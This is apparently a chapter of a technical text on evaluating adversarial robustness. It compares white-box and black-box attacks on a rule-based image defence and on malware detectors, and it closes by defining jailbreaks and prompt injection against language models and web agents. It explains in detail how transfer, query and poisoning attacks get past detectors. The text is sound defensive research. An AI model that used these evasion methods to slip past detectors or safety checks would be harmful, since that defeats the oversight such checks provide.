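Comparing accuracy with and without the check helps explain how an attack that ignores the rules can get past a check made of rules. The check doesn't alter the network, so the difference between the two accuracies should be the share of altered photographs that fooled the network but not the check. The next table calculates this share for the fine-tuned, rule-trained classifier, assuming that both accuracies come from the same photographs.

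| Attack | Fooled the network | Also passed the check | Share of successful fakes that the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA, weights and rules | 68.3% | 39.3% | 58% |
| APGD-CE, weights | 48.9% | 33.4% | 68% |
| APGD-T, weights | 82.0% | 2.7% | 3% |
| MKA, substitute | 23.3% | 1.7% | 7% |
| APGD-CE, substitute | 42.5% | 17.8% | 42% |
| APGD-T, substitute | 11.2% | 0.1% | 1% |

APGD-CE and APGD-T both ignore the domain rules, but the check caught their adversarial examples at very different rates. Among examples that fooled the network, those from APGD-CE passed the check more often than those from the attack designed to pass it. APGD-T fooled the network far more often, but the check caught nearly all of its examples.

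Melacci and colleagues attribute the success of APGD-CE to its confident errors, which fell in regions where a wrong answer satisfies the rules. They plotted the classification error of each fake against its constraint loss, using attacks prepared on a substitute for a last-layer classifier. No fake with a moderate error had a very low constraint loss, which suggests that small errors tend to break the rules. But some of the APGD-CE fakes with the largest errors satisfied the rules. Nothing visible in the pictures showed which fakes would break the rules.

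The comparison between APGD-CE and MKA has a serious weakness, because the two attacks differ in more than their use of the rules. APGD-CE has an adaptive step size, momentum and five random restarts, while MKA uses plain projected gradient descent. MKA's coefficient α also may not have been the best choice, because Melacci and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that minimised the attack's objective, which is not necessarily the one that got the most fakes accepted. Adding the constraint loss to APGD-CE might leave much less than 60.7%.

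The choice of optimiser can change accuracy by more than the entire gap. Sotgiu, one of the designers of the rule-based defence, compared two versions of projected gradient descent in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023). Both attacks had full knowledge of their target, a detector that compares inputs with stored examples at several layers of a network. On small colour photographs, the standard version left an accuracy of 95%, because it tended to get stuck where the gradient was almost zero. A version that also tried larger steps left 53%. Better steps alone therefore lowered accuracy by 42 points, although the detector and pictures were different from those in the tests of the rule-based defence.

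The AutoAttack results in the final version of Melacci and colleagues' paper show that an attacker can get past the check without knowing the rules. In the 2020 version, they tested the defence only with MKA, so a reader could easily have concluded that this knowledge was necessary.

### The gap on classifiers that have no rules

If the missing rules caused most of the gap, the gap should be much smaller on a classifier that uses no rules. One way to test this is to compare the strongest single attack of each kind, white-box and black-box, since a real attacker would choose the one that works best.

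| Fine-tuned classifier | Strongest attack with the weights | Strongest attack with a substitute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, no check | 12.9% (APGD-T) | 47.2% (APGD-CE) | 34.3 points |
| Rule-trained, with check | 60.7% (MKA) | 82.2% (APGD-CE) | 21.5 points |

The paper does not report either gap, but both can be calculated by subtracting its published accuracies. The gap was larger on the classifier that used no rules, so a large gap does not show that the attacker lacks knowledge of the rules. The result for Neural Rejection also supports this conclusion. On the fine-tuned classifier with that defence, accuracy under APGD-CE was 38.3% when the attack used the classifier's weights and 79.2% when it used the substitute model, a gap of 40.9 points.

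For the last-layer classifiers with rule training and the check, the strongest attacks left 47.8% when the attacker had the weights and 56.0% when the attacker used a substitute, a gap of only 8.2 points. The rules were the same as for the fine-tuned classifier, and the black-box attacker knew just as little about them, but less of the network was secret. If the attacker built the substitute from the same public ResNet50, the substitute shared every weight with the target except those of the final layer. That would explain the small gap, and it would mean that the gap depended more on the hidden weights than on the hidden rules.

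Some evidence suggests that the black-box attacker suffered from not knowing the rules. With MKA alone, adding the check to the fine-tuned classifier that had no rule training widened the gap from 25.6 to 49.6 points, as one would expect. On the rule-trained classifier, however, adding the check narrowed the gap from 45.0 to 37.6 points. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because black-box accuracy there was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

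Scoring the defence by the strongest single attack can overstate its worst-case accuracy, because two attacks with similar scores may succeed on different photographs. A stricter test would count a photograph as lost if any of the attacks succeeded on it. The published averages give only upper and lower limits for that test. If all the attacks ran on the same photographs, the full defence's strict accuracy lies between 24.3% and 60.7% against attackers with the weights, and between 80.2% and 82.2% against attackers with a substitute. The strict gap could therefore be anything from 19.5 to 57.9 points.

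### How much of the gap the rules can explain

On the full defence, one can get from 98.3% to 60.7% in three steps:

1. Replace the black-box MKA attack with APGD-CE, still prepared on the substitute. Accuracy falls by 16.1 points, to 82.2%.
2. Give APGD-CE the true weights. Accuracy falls by 15.6 points, to 66.6%.
3. Replace APGD-CE with the rule-aware MKA attack. Accuracy falls by 5.9 points, to 60.7%.

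The first two steps use no rules and account for 31.7 of the 37.6 points, or 84%. The first step uses no secret information at all, since it only swaps a weaker attack for a stronger one. So an attacker with the weights and a good optimiser can do at least 84% of the extra damage without the rules.

In this sequence, knowing the rules accounts for at most the remaining 5.9 points, and some or all of those may come from the change of attack. The rules could still be worth more than that, because a stronger rule-aware attack could have gone below 60.7%, and the difference between it and an equally strong rule-blind attack might be large. The experiments also don't show how much the rules would help an attacker who has only a substitute.

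Melacci and colleagues say in their abstract that the rules help detect attacks "especially if such constraints are not known to the attacker". This may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because they never compared equally strong attackers who differed only in whether they knew the rules.

### Weaker results on the other two datasets

CIFAR-100 is harder for these networks, which labelled only about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly. The changes were also much smaller. A change of length 0.03, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-100 picture, alters each number by about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers in per cent.

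| Classifier | No attack | MKA, weights and rules | APGD-CE, weights | Square, target's scores | MKA, substitute | APGD-CE, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, no check | 59.4 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 57.2 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Rule-trained | 60.0 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 60.1 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Rule-trained, with check | 56.7 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 67.0 | 60.2 | 59.5 |

Against the white-box MKA attack, the check added 6.2 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.0 on ANIMALS. Even the 6.2 points may overstate the check's value against attacks. Square had almost no effect on the rule-trained network, whose accuracy was 60.1% under attack and 60.0% without one, yet the check raised the score under Square by 6.9 points. Most of that gain must come from refusing photographs that the network would have got wrong without an attack.

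Melacci and colleagues blame the weak results on the simple rules and the pairing of narrow and broad classes. The constraint loss was also higher on ordinary photographs, so the threshold had to be set higher.

Knowing the rules explains very little of the gap here. On the full defence, the gap was 22.6 points with MKA and 21.7 with APGD-CE, which ignored the rules in both the white-box and black-box attacks. On the last-layer classifier with the check but no rule training, the MKA gap almost disappeared, with 26.9% for the attacker who had the weights and the rules and 27.6% for the attacker who had neither. The second attacker seems to have needed only a substitute that was nearly a copy of the target.

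One result suggests that the rules did help attackers on CIFAR-100. Without the check, APGD-CE did more damage than the white-box MKA attack on four of the five networks, but with the check, MKA did more damage on all five, by 0.2 to 6.4 points. This would be expected if MKA's use of the rules got its fakes past the check. But on some networks the MKA attack from the substitute, which did not use the rules, also passed the check more easily than APGD-CE, so other features of MKA may be responsible. The appendix also doesn't give the value of α for CIFAR-100, though it does for the other two datasets.

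On PASCAL-Part, a photograph can show several main classes at once, so Melacci and colleagues ran only MKA. They measured F1, a score that falls both when the network misses a label and when it adds a wrong one. For the fine-tuned network, training with the rules raised F1 on ordinary photographs from 70.4% to 75.0%. Under attack, the check worked better on networks trained without the rules. Melacci and colleagues think this is because small parts such as headlights are hard to recognise, and false detections of parts mislead a network that is learning from the rules. They did not run an attack that used the true weights but ignored the rules, so nobody can separate the effect of knowing the weights from the effect of knowing the rules on this dataset.

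### Incomplete and incorrect rules

Real rule sets have omissions and mistakes. Melacci and colleagues tested the effects of both on ANIMALS. They retrained their fine-tuned classifiers for each rule set and attacked them with MKA, using perturbations of length up to 0.5.

The incomplete sets omitted the rules that mention mammals, the rules that mention birds, or both, leaving 9, 11 and 4 of the 16 if-then rules. Under black-box attack, the check worked better with more rules, but it helped even with the smallest set. The four rules in that set identify the cheetah, tiger, giraffe and zebra from features such as dark spots and black stripes. None of them applies to an albatross that the network mistakes for an ostrich. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the rule that exactly one main class must be present, which has ten times the weight of the others and is the only rule the black-box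 attacker knew.

Under white-box attack, accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of rules grew. Extra rules gave the defender more to check but also gave the attacker more guidance. This is consistent with rules losing value when the attacker knows them, but it doesn't prove it, because the white-box attacker also had the weights.

For the incorrect sets, Melacci and colleagues made four changes at a time, in three different ways:

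- They altered existing rules, so that, for example, feathers implied a mammal.
- They added false rules, such as that anything that flies is a mammal.
- They loosened the conclusions of correct rules, so that the features of a zebra implied "zebra or tiger".

The check still improved accuracy under black-box attack with all three incorrect sets of rules, though by somewhat less than with the correct rules. It adds up violations of all the rules, so the correct rules in each set partly made up for the incorrect ones. False additions did more harm than altered rules, and loosened conclusions did the most. A loosened rule still holds for a real zebra, but the attacker can make the network label a zebra as a tiger without breaking the rule. In all three cases, the check worked better on a network that had not learned from the faulty rules. The white-box attack did about as much damage as it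 did with the correct rules.

In all of these tests, the white-box attacker had exactly the same rules as the defender, including the false ones. An attacker who has to infer the rules will probably miss some and get others wrong. Melacci and colleagues never tested an attacker who knew only some of the defender's sixteen rules or had mistaken versions of them. In 2023, Sotgiu still listed the difficulty of inferring the rules as an open issue.

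## Which missing knowledge costs the attacker how much

An attack built on a substitute model is weaker against any classifier, whether or not the classifier checks rules, mainly because the substitute's gradients point in different directions from the target's. For small changes to the input, a short calculation gives the size of this loss. Experiments on malware detectors and image classifiers also show how much an attack weakens when the attacker lacks other things, such as the features or the training data.

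### Why an attack weakens on its way to the target

The attacker wants to raise the target's classification loss, a number that is low when the classifier is confidently right and high when it is wrong. This loss is roughly linear close to the original input, so its rise is approximately the sum of the changes in each input number, each multiplied by the gradient's entry for that number. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses this approximation to work out how much of an attack's strength remains after the transfer.

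Write g for the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ for the gradient of the substitute's. If the attacker may change the input by a length of at most ε, the best change on the substitute points along ĝ. On the target, that change raises the loss by

ε × (ĝ · g) / |ĝ|,

where ĝ · g is the sum of the products of matching entries and |ĝ| is the length of ĝ. An attacker with the true weights has ĝ = g and gets a rise of ε × |g|. Dividing the first rise by the second gives

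R = (ĝ · g) / (|ĝ| × |g|).

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If it is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer.

Take an input of only two numbers, a target gradient of (3, 4) and an ε of 0.1. The table compares three attackers.

| Gradient the attacker uses | Cosine | Change to the input | Rise in the target's loss |
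|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), from the target itself | 1 | (0.060, 0.080) | 0.50 |
| (4, 3), from an aligned substitute | 0.96 | (0.080, 0.060) | 0.48 |
| (3, −2), from a nearly perpendicular substitute | 0.06 | (0.083, −0.055) | 0.03 |

If the loss has to rise by 0.3 before the target gives a wrong answer, the first two attacks work and the last one fails. The nearly perpendicular substitute has the right sign for the first number and the wrong sign for the second, so the two effects almost cancel. An attacker using this substitute would need a change of length 1.08 to raise the loss by 0.3, 18 times the length needed by the attacker with the weights.

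Evenly darkening the picture in the earlier toy cat classifier was a milder case of the same thing. The cosine was 0.58, so the logit fell by 0.52 instead of the 0.9 that the best change would have produced.

Many image experiments limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change. The best attack under that limit moves every number by the full ε, so only the signs of the gradient matter. In the two-number example, an attack using the aligned substitute's gradient would work as well as one using the target's own, because both signs are right. Using the nearly perpendicular substitute would lower the target's loss by 0.1.

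By this formula, the white-box and black-box attacks differ in loss by ε × |g| × (1 − R). A small gap can therefore mean that the attacker has a well-aligned substitute, or that the target's gradient is small and neither attack can raise the loss much. Because a classifier's answer changes only when the loss passes a threshold, an attack with a cosine of 0.7 can lose almost none of its success when ε is large and nearly all of it when ε is small.

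All this is exact only if the loss has no curvature. Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for small changes, and for larger ones if the classifier is close to linear. Real attacks take many steps, and the angle between the gradients can change at every step.

### What makes a good substitute

To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each substitute on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker never queried the target. The classifiers ranged from simple linear models to neural networks and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type.

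Attacks transferred better when the substitute's gradients were better aligned with the target's, as the formula predicts. Attacks built on simpler substitutes also transferred better on average. A complex model's loss has many small bumps that depend on the particular training examples, and an attack can settle on a bump that the target doesn't have. A simpler model has a smoother loss, so an attack that works on it is more likely to work on other models.

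Having less data weakened the attacks surprisingly little. When Demontis and colleagues trained the substitutes on 1,180 pictures, 20% of the attacker's digits, attacks from the simpler substitutes did about as much damage as before. The main findings held up in a second test on Android applications, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a piece of malware.

The target's own weaknesses also affect whether an attack succeeds, whatever substitute the attacker uses. In one random forest that classified digits, a tree separated eights from nines by testing whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output. An attacker can cross such a threshold without knowing about it, because an attack of limited length changes nearly every pixel a little.

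These attacks pushed each input as far into the wrong class as the limit allowed, because confident errors tend to transfer better than those that barely cross the boundary. Melacci and colleagues' uncapped black-box attack probably had the same advantage, and the substitute's gradients should also have aligned well with the target's, since the two models shared an architecture.

An attacker who lacks the target's gradient can't measure its cosine with the substitute's gradient, so they can only guess how well the two are aligned.

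### When the target has special training against attacks

The digits and malware tests used ordinary models. Developers can also harden a classifier by adversarial training, which means attacking it during training and teaching it the right answers for the attacked inputs. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested how this affects black-box attacks, using 5,000 photographs from ImageNet. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

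Most transfer attacks had much lower success rates against an adversarially trained network. LGV, which prepares its examples on many slight variations of one substitute model, fooled an undefended ResNet50 on 90.1% of photographs but an adversarially trained ResNet50 on only 2.9%. The success rate of TREMBA, which combines substitute models with queries to the target, fell from 89.6% to 3.6%. The white-box suite AutoAttack still fooled the adversarially trained network on 43.8% of photographs.

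These figures alone don't show that hiding the weights of a hardened model makes it almost safe, because the substitutes were ordinary networks that had never been trained on attacked pictures. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with hardened substitutes, which anyone can download from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The table shows success rates against Swin-L, the strongest single model on that leaderboard at the time.

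| Attack on Swin-L | Ordinary substitutes | Hardened substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST (transfer) | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES (transfer with queries) | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Square (queries only) | 8.7%, no substitute | 8.7%, no substitute |
| AutoAttack (true weights) | 26.0%, no substitute | 26.0%, no substitute |

BASES got 5% of the way to AutoAttack's success rate with ordinary substitutes and 48% of the way with hardened ones. Switching to hardened substitutes closed 11.3 of the 24.7 points between BASES and AutoAttack. With ordinary substitutes, the transfer attacks did worse than Square, which used no substitute.

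Better substitutes raised the success rate by an average of 6.42 percentage points across all the attacks and hardened targets. The paper's discussion calls this figure a maximum ("up to 6.42%"), but it must be an average, because the gain for BASES on Swin-L alone was 11.3 points. The introduction gives the average as 6.49 points.

The BASES result probably overstates the attacker's success, because its hardened substitutes included Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design as the target that the same developers had hardened in the same way. GHOST is better evidence that the substitute doesn't have to resemble the target closely, because its hardened substitute was a WideResNet, which has quite a different architecture. In the comparison with AutoAttack, some of the remaining difference may come from AutoAttack's extra attempts rather than its access to the weights, since it runs four attacks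 on each photograph and counts a success if any of them works.

Gradient alignment explains the improvement. On 1,000 photographs, Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each substitute's gradients and each target's. The gradients of hardened targets aligned better with those of hardened substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the two networks differed a lot in architecture and size. Adversarial training seems to change which parts of a picture a network responds to, in a similar way across architectures.

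Here the attacker needed to know only whether the target had been hardened. When the attacker wrongly assumed it had and used hardened substitutes against the undefended ResNet50, success fell by 35.2 points on average, and the success rate of BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9%.

A defence that mixes models can partly align with the attacker's substitute model without any effort from the attacker. One system in the test combined a hardened network with an ordinary one and ranked second on the leaderboard for robustness to AutoAttack. Yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models that had only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect this happened because the ordinary network resembled the attackers' ordinary substitutes.

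As with adversarial training, a substitute trained with the defender's rules might be better aligned with the defender's network. An attacker who lacks the exact rules could test this by training substitutes with different plausible sets of rules. Melacci and colleagues did not run such a comparison.

All of these targets were image classifiers. Djilani and colleagues left out large general-purpose models such as GPT and CLIP, saying that research on hardening them was too young for a benchmark. The attack success rates they report therefore can't be applied to a closed chat model that accepts images.

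### Taking away one kind of knowledge at a time

In the tests so far, the attacker could see every feature the target used. That is a safe assumption for photographs, because the features are the pixels. But a malware detector may compute hundreds of quantities from a file, and its developers can keep some of them secret.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked one such detector, PDFrate, a public service that checked PDF files for malware. It computed 202 features from each file and passed them to 1,000 decision trees. The file's score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious. Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious files that scored almost 100% and altered them without breaking the malicious part.

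They tested four levels of knowledge. The attacker always knew most of the features, but the levels differed in whether the attacker also had the training data and knew the type of classifier. The attacker with neither trained a substitute on about 10,000 other PDF files and lowered the median score to about 33%. With both, the median fell to about 28%. Lacking both therefore reduced the drop in the median from about 72 points to about 67. With a flagging threshold of 50%, at least half of the altered files would have passed PDFrate in either case.

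Šrndić and Laskov did not test an attacker who knew little about the features, because they knew of no technique for that case. Their attacker still did not know every feature, since PDFrate's developers had described only 135 of the 202, and the attack could alter just 68. A local copy of the detector without the undisclosed features gave scores similar to the real ones, so keeping a third of the features secret offered little protection, perhaps because the known features already contained much of the same information.

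In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) directly varied how much the attacker knew about the features. "FAIL" stands for four things an attacker can have more or less of: features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage (the power to change features rather than just know them). The researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and attacked it with JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a lot instead of all pixels by a little. They ran 100 attacks in each test.

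They also tested poisoning attacks on a classifier of small colour photographs and an Android malware detector. In these attacks, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen input. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on the target.

| What the attacker lacked | Altered digits | Poisoned photo classifier | Poisoned malware detector |
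|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact architecture or training method | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |

In the digit and malware tests, not knowing all the features reduced the attacker's success more than any other gap in knowledge. Suciu and colleagues hid features in the digit test by cropping a border three or six pixels wide from every picture the attacker saw. The attacker trained a substitute on the cropped pictures and fooled it in at least 67% of attempts, but the same changes almost never fooled the target. In the malware test, the attacker knew 20% or 60% of the features. They concluded that keeping features secret was a promising defence.

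The poisoned photo classifier is a counterexample. Hiding part of each picture from the attacker hardly mattered there, and neither did hiding anything else on the list. How much a missing piece of knowledge hinders the attacker depends on both the attack and the system under attack.

The digit results need a further correction because only the attacker with full knowledge used the target itself. Every other attacker had to train a substitute, and so lacked the target's weights as well as the item being tested. Even in the mildest case, where the attacker had the right architecture and 70% of the training data, success fell from 80% to 18%. Missing weights may therefore explain most of the 73 to 77 point drop seen when the attacker also lacked features, and the cropped border itself may account for only the last 11 to 15 points. Separating the two effects would require an attacker who trains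 the same network on the same data from a different random start, and Suciu and colleagues ran no such test.

These results look much worse for the attacker than those of Demontis and colleagues, whose substitutes did well with a fifth of the data. The attack method may explain much of the difference. JSMA normally stops changing an input as soon as the substitute misclassifies it, and an input that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may not cross the target's. Demontis and colleagues changed inputs by the full amount allowed, and their attacker only had to confuse two digits. In an earlier study, JSMA attacks transferred more than 80% of the time. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to how that study's attacker generated extra training examples, which made the substitute a closer copy of the target.

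Success also depended on how much of the picture the attacker could alter. When the digit attacker had the weights but could alter only 18% of the picture, its success rate fell to 4%. The rate was 34% when it could alter 41% of the picture, and back to 80% when it could alter 62%.

Judging by these studies, missing training data is usually the easiest gap for the attacker to fill, because similar data can replace it. Missing features can hinder the attacker far more, but only if the known features don't reveal the same information. Missing weights are a serious handicap when the attack is fragile or the permitted change is small.

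### Where unknown output rules fit

None of these studies withheld a rule about the classifier's outputs. In the FAIL scheme, the rules that the attacker lacked in Melacci and colleagues' tests come closest to the algorithm, since they help decide what the system does with an input. Suciu and colleagues put feature squeezing, another defence with a detector, partly under that heading. The rules don't count as features, because the attacker saw every pixel, or as data, although well-labelled data might reveal them. We can't infer the effect of unknown rules from the 10–20% success rate for an unknown architecture, because an attacker with the wrong architecture still knows what counts as success.

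Rules about inputs belong mostly under leverage. The attackers who targeted PDFrate ran into these rules constantly. Their calculations sometimes produced a negative file size, and in one case an author's name with a length of zero but eleven characters. They could see such conflicts as soon as they built the file, without querying PDFrate.

An attacker who breaks an output rule gets no such warning, as the two-number example shows once we add a check. The target's gradient is still (3, 4), ε is still 0.1, and the loss must still rise by 0.3 for a wrong answer. The check refuses the input if the constraint loss rises by more than 0.1, and the gradient of the constraint loss is (5, 0). The numbers are invented.

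| Attacker | Change to the input | Rise in classification loss | Rise in constraint loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, no rules | (0.060, 0.080) | 0.50 | 0.30 | refused |
| True weights and rules | (0, 0.100) | 0.40 | 0 | accepted |
| Substitute with gradient (1, 6), no rules | (0.016, 0.099) | 0.44 | 0.08 | accepted |

The attacker with perfect gradients but no knowledge of the rules does the most damage to the classification, but the attack fails. The attacker who knows the rules does a fifth less damage and succeeds. The third attacker uses a substitute model whose gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.89 with the true gradient. This attack succeeds by luck, because the error in the gradient moves the input away from a rule violation.

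To attack a rule-based defence through a substitute model, a rule-aware attacker needs the substitute's gradients to point in nearly the same direction as the target's for both the classification loss and the constraint loss. This is harder when the constraint loss depends on hidden auxiliary classes, because the attacker must also train the substitute to recognise those classes.

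## When a measured gap misleads

A measured gap compares two particular attacks, and either may be weaker than it could be. Suppose the best possible attack with the weights would leave a classifier 20% accuracy, and the best possible attack without them would leave 50%. The true gap is 30 points. A tester whose white-box attack gets stuck and leaves 70% will measure a gap of −20 points. A tester with a perfect white-box attack but a feeble black-box one that leaves 90% will measure 70 points. In general,

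measured gap = true gap + b − w,

where b and w are the points by which the black-box and white-box attacks fall short of the best possible ones. Nobody knows the best possible attack, so testers can shrink b and w only by trying harder to break the defence.

The true gap can't be negative, because an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run a black-box attack.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

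A white-box attack can get stuck because the defence flattens the slopes that the attack follows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines a defence of this kind called thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a one for every tenth that the value exceeds. The classifier receives only these digits. Raising the pixel to 0.67 changes none of them, so the score stays the same and the slope is zero. Just above 0.7, the seventh digit flips and the score jumps. Because the score is flat everywhere except at these jumps, projected gradient descent has no slope to follow.

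Small changes can still fool the classifier. If the attacker may move each value by up to 0.031 and the values are evenly spread, more than half of them lie close enough to a step to cross it. A transfer attack gets its gradients from a substitute model without the staircase, so it can push pixels over the steps even if the attacker doesn't know where they are.

The designers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and built a white-box attack for it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 80% under that attack and 67% under a transfer attack, so the measured gap was −13 points. Athalye and colleagues then treated each step in the encoding as a smooth ramp when computing gradients, but kept the real steps when running the classifier. Accuracy fell to 30%, so the gap for the same defence became +37 points. Adversarial training alone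 kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

This was one of nine defences in their study, all from one 2018 conference and all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partially. Some of the seven used randomness, which gives the attacker a different gradient on every run. The designers of one randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random runs and cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

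A black-box attack that beats the white-box one is a warning sign of hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues list four others:

- A single-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no size limit.

The last sign is easy to check on a classifier with rules. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a photograph of an albatross with a real photograph of an ostrich that the defence accepts, so accuracy under attack must reach zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is missing inputs that fool the defence.

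A defence that shows none of these signs may still be obscuring its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, although it doesn't catch every case.

On the animal photographs, the full rule-based defence did not show the main warning sign, since MKA and both APGD attacks did more damage with the true weights than with a substitute. Its constraint loss has no steps, but it does have nearly flat stretches. For "cat implies animal", the size of the penalty's slope with respect to the "animal" logit is f_cat × f_animal × (1 − f_animal). With "cat" at 0.9, the slope is 0.144 when "animal" is at 0.2, but only 0.0009 when "animal" is at 0.001, even though the rule is then more badly broken. The gradient may therefore be too small to guide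 a rule-aware attack when the rule is badly broken, which could partly explain the white-box accuracy of 60.7%.

### Black-box attacks that ignore the defence

Weak black-box attacks, by contrast, make the gap look large. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) argued that designers of defences had concentrated on white-box tests and run few serious black-box ones. They tested nine recent defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothes.

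Mahmood and colleagues' stronger attacker had between 1% and 100% of the defender's training pictures. This attacker replaced the original labels with labels from the defended system, then trained a substitute model on them. The substitute therefore learned to imitate the classifier together with its defence. They call this attack adaptive, though the attacker adapts only to the system's outputs and needn't know how the defence works. A weaker attacker had all the training pictures with their original labels but could not query the system.

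The improvement under each attack is the defended network's accuracy minus the undefended network's. Against the adaptive attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset. The exceptions were Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd on CIFAR-10, and Buffer Zones and Barrage of Random Transforms on Fashion-MNIST. The strongest version of Buffer Zones improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 66.7 points against the attack that did most damage to the undefended network, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 17 points.

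These results don't show that adaptation was what mattered. The defences that did best against the weaker attacker were largely the same ones, so many of the nine may offer little protection against any transfer attack. The improvement also isn't the gap as defined here, because it compares two systems under one attack rather than one system under two attacks.

Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd can both refuse inputs, and Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this deprives the attacker of training data. A refused picture comes back without a class label, so the attacker can't use it to train an ordinary substitute model. The rule-based defence would have the same effect, but it refuses few ordinary pictures, so the effect on those may be small.

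No attacker in the black-box tests of the rule-based defence adapted to it, either by using its answers or by knowing how it works. The 98.3% accuracy under black-box MKA was therefore measured against an attacker who didn't know there was a check to get past. Even for that attacker, b was at least 16.1 points, because APGD-CE, which was equally uninformed, did 16.1 points more damage than MKA.

A fairer black-box test would include an attacker who knows how the defence works but lacks the weights. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI systems that use websites on a person's behalf, compares an adaptive attacker of this kind, who is given the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, with one who doesn't know the defence. The comparison still changes two things at once, because the adaptive attacker may also query the defended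 system for up to ten rounds, while the other uses a fixed attack.

Some defences stop one type of black-box attack but not others. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, added random noise to a classifier's scores and cut the success of a well-known query attack to 0%. The attack estimates each slope by moving a pixel up and down by 0.0001 and dividing the change in its loss by 0.0002. This division also magnifies any noise 5,000 times. If the noise shifts the difference by just 0.01, the estimated slope is off by 50, while the slopes in the toy cat classifier were 2, −1 and 2. The noise does not affect a transfer attack that makes no queries. A tester who ran only the query attack would therefore measure a huge gap that would not show whether the defence protects against transfer.

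### How the scoring moves the gap

Even with two good attacks, the gap depends on how the tester scores the results. Suppose a hypothetical defence is tested on 1,000 photographs, with changes of length up to 0.5. Under white-box attack, the system labels 300 correctly, refuses 200 and mislabels 500. Under black-box attack, it labels 500 correctly, refuses 400 and mislabels 100. The table shows the defence's scores under several scoring methods.

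| Scoring | Black-box accuracy | White-box accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as correct | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Refusals count as failures | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Refusals left out of the count | 83.3% | 37.5% | 45.8 |
| White-box limit raised to 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Both limits raised to 2 | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| Two attacks of each kind, worst case per photograph | 88% | 20% | 68 |

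Whether a refusal should count as correct depends on how the system is used. A mail filter that quarantines a malicious file has done its job, but a car that gets no answer about a stop sign still has to act. Counting refusals as correct raises the score more on the test with more refusals, which in this example is the black-box test. The same is likely for rule-based defences generally, because attacks made without knowledge of the rules tend to break them.

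The next two rows of the table use different size limits, and again refusals count as correct. Giving the white-box attacker a larger limit than the black-box attacker inflates the gap. Equal limits can mislead too, because the gap is close to zero both at very small limits, where neither attack works, and at very large ones, where both do. A gap measured at a single limit may therefore be near its largest or near zero. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy at several limits.

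In the last row, each attacker has two attacks. The two white-box attacks each fool the system on 500 photographs, 200 of which are the same, so together they fool it on 800. The two black-box attacks each fool it on 100, 80 of which are the same, so together they fool it on 120. An average over the attacks would still show accuracies of 50% and 90%. Athalye and colleagues recommend the worst-case count, which includes every photograph on which at least one attack succeeds, but the published averages for the rule-based defence aren't enough to calculate it.

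### Twelve defences tested again

The largest recent re-evaluation concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in an e-mail or web page so that a model working for someone else will obey it. Designers of defences usually test them on a fixed set of jailbreaks or prompt injections.

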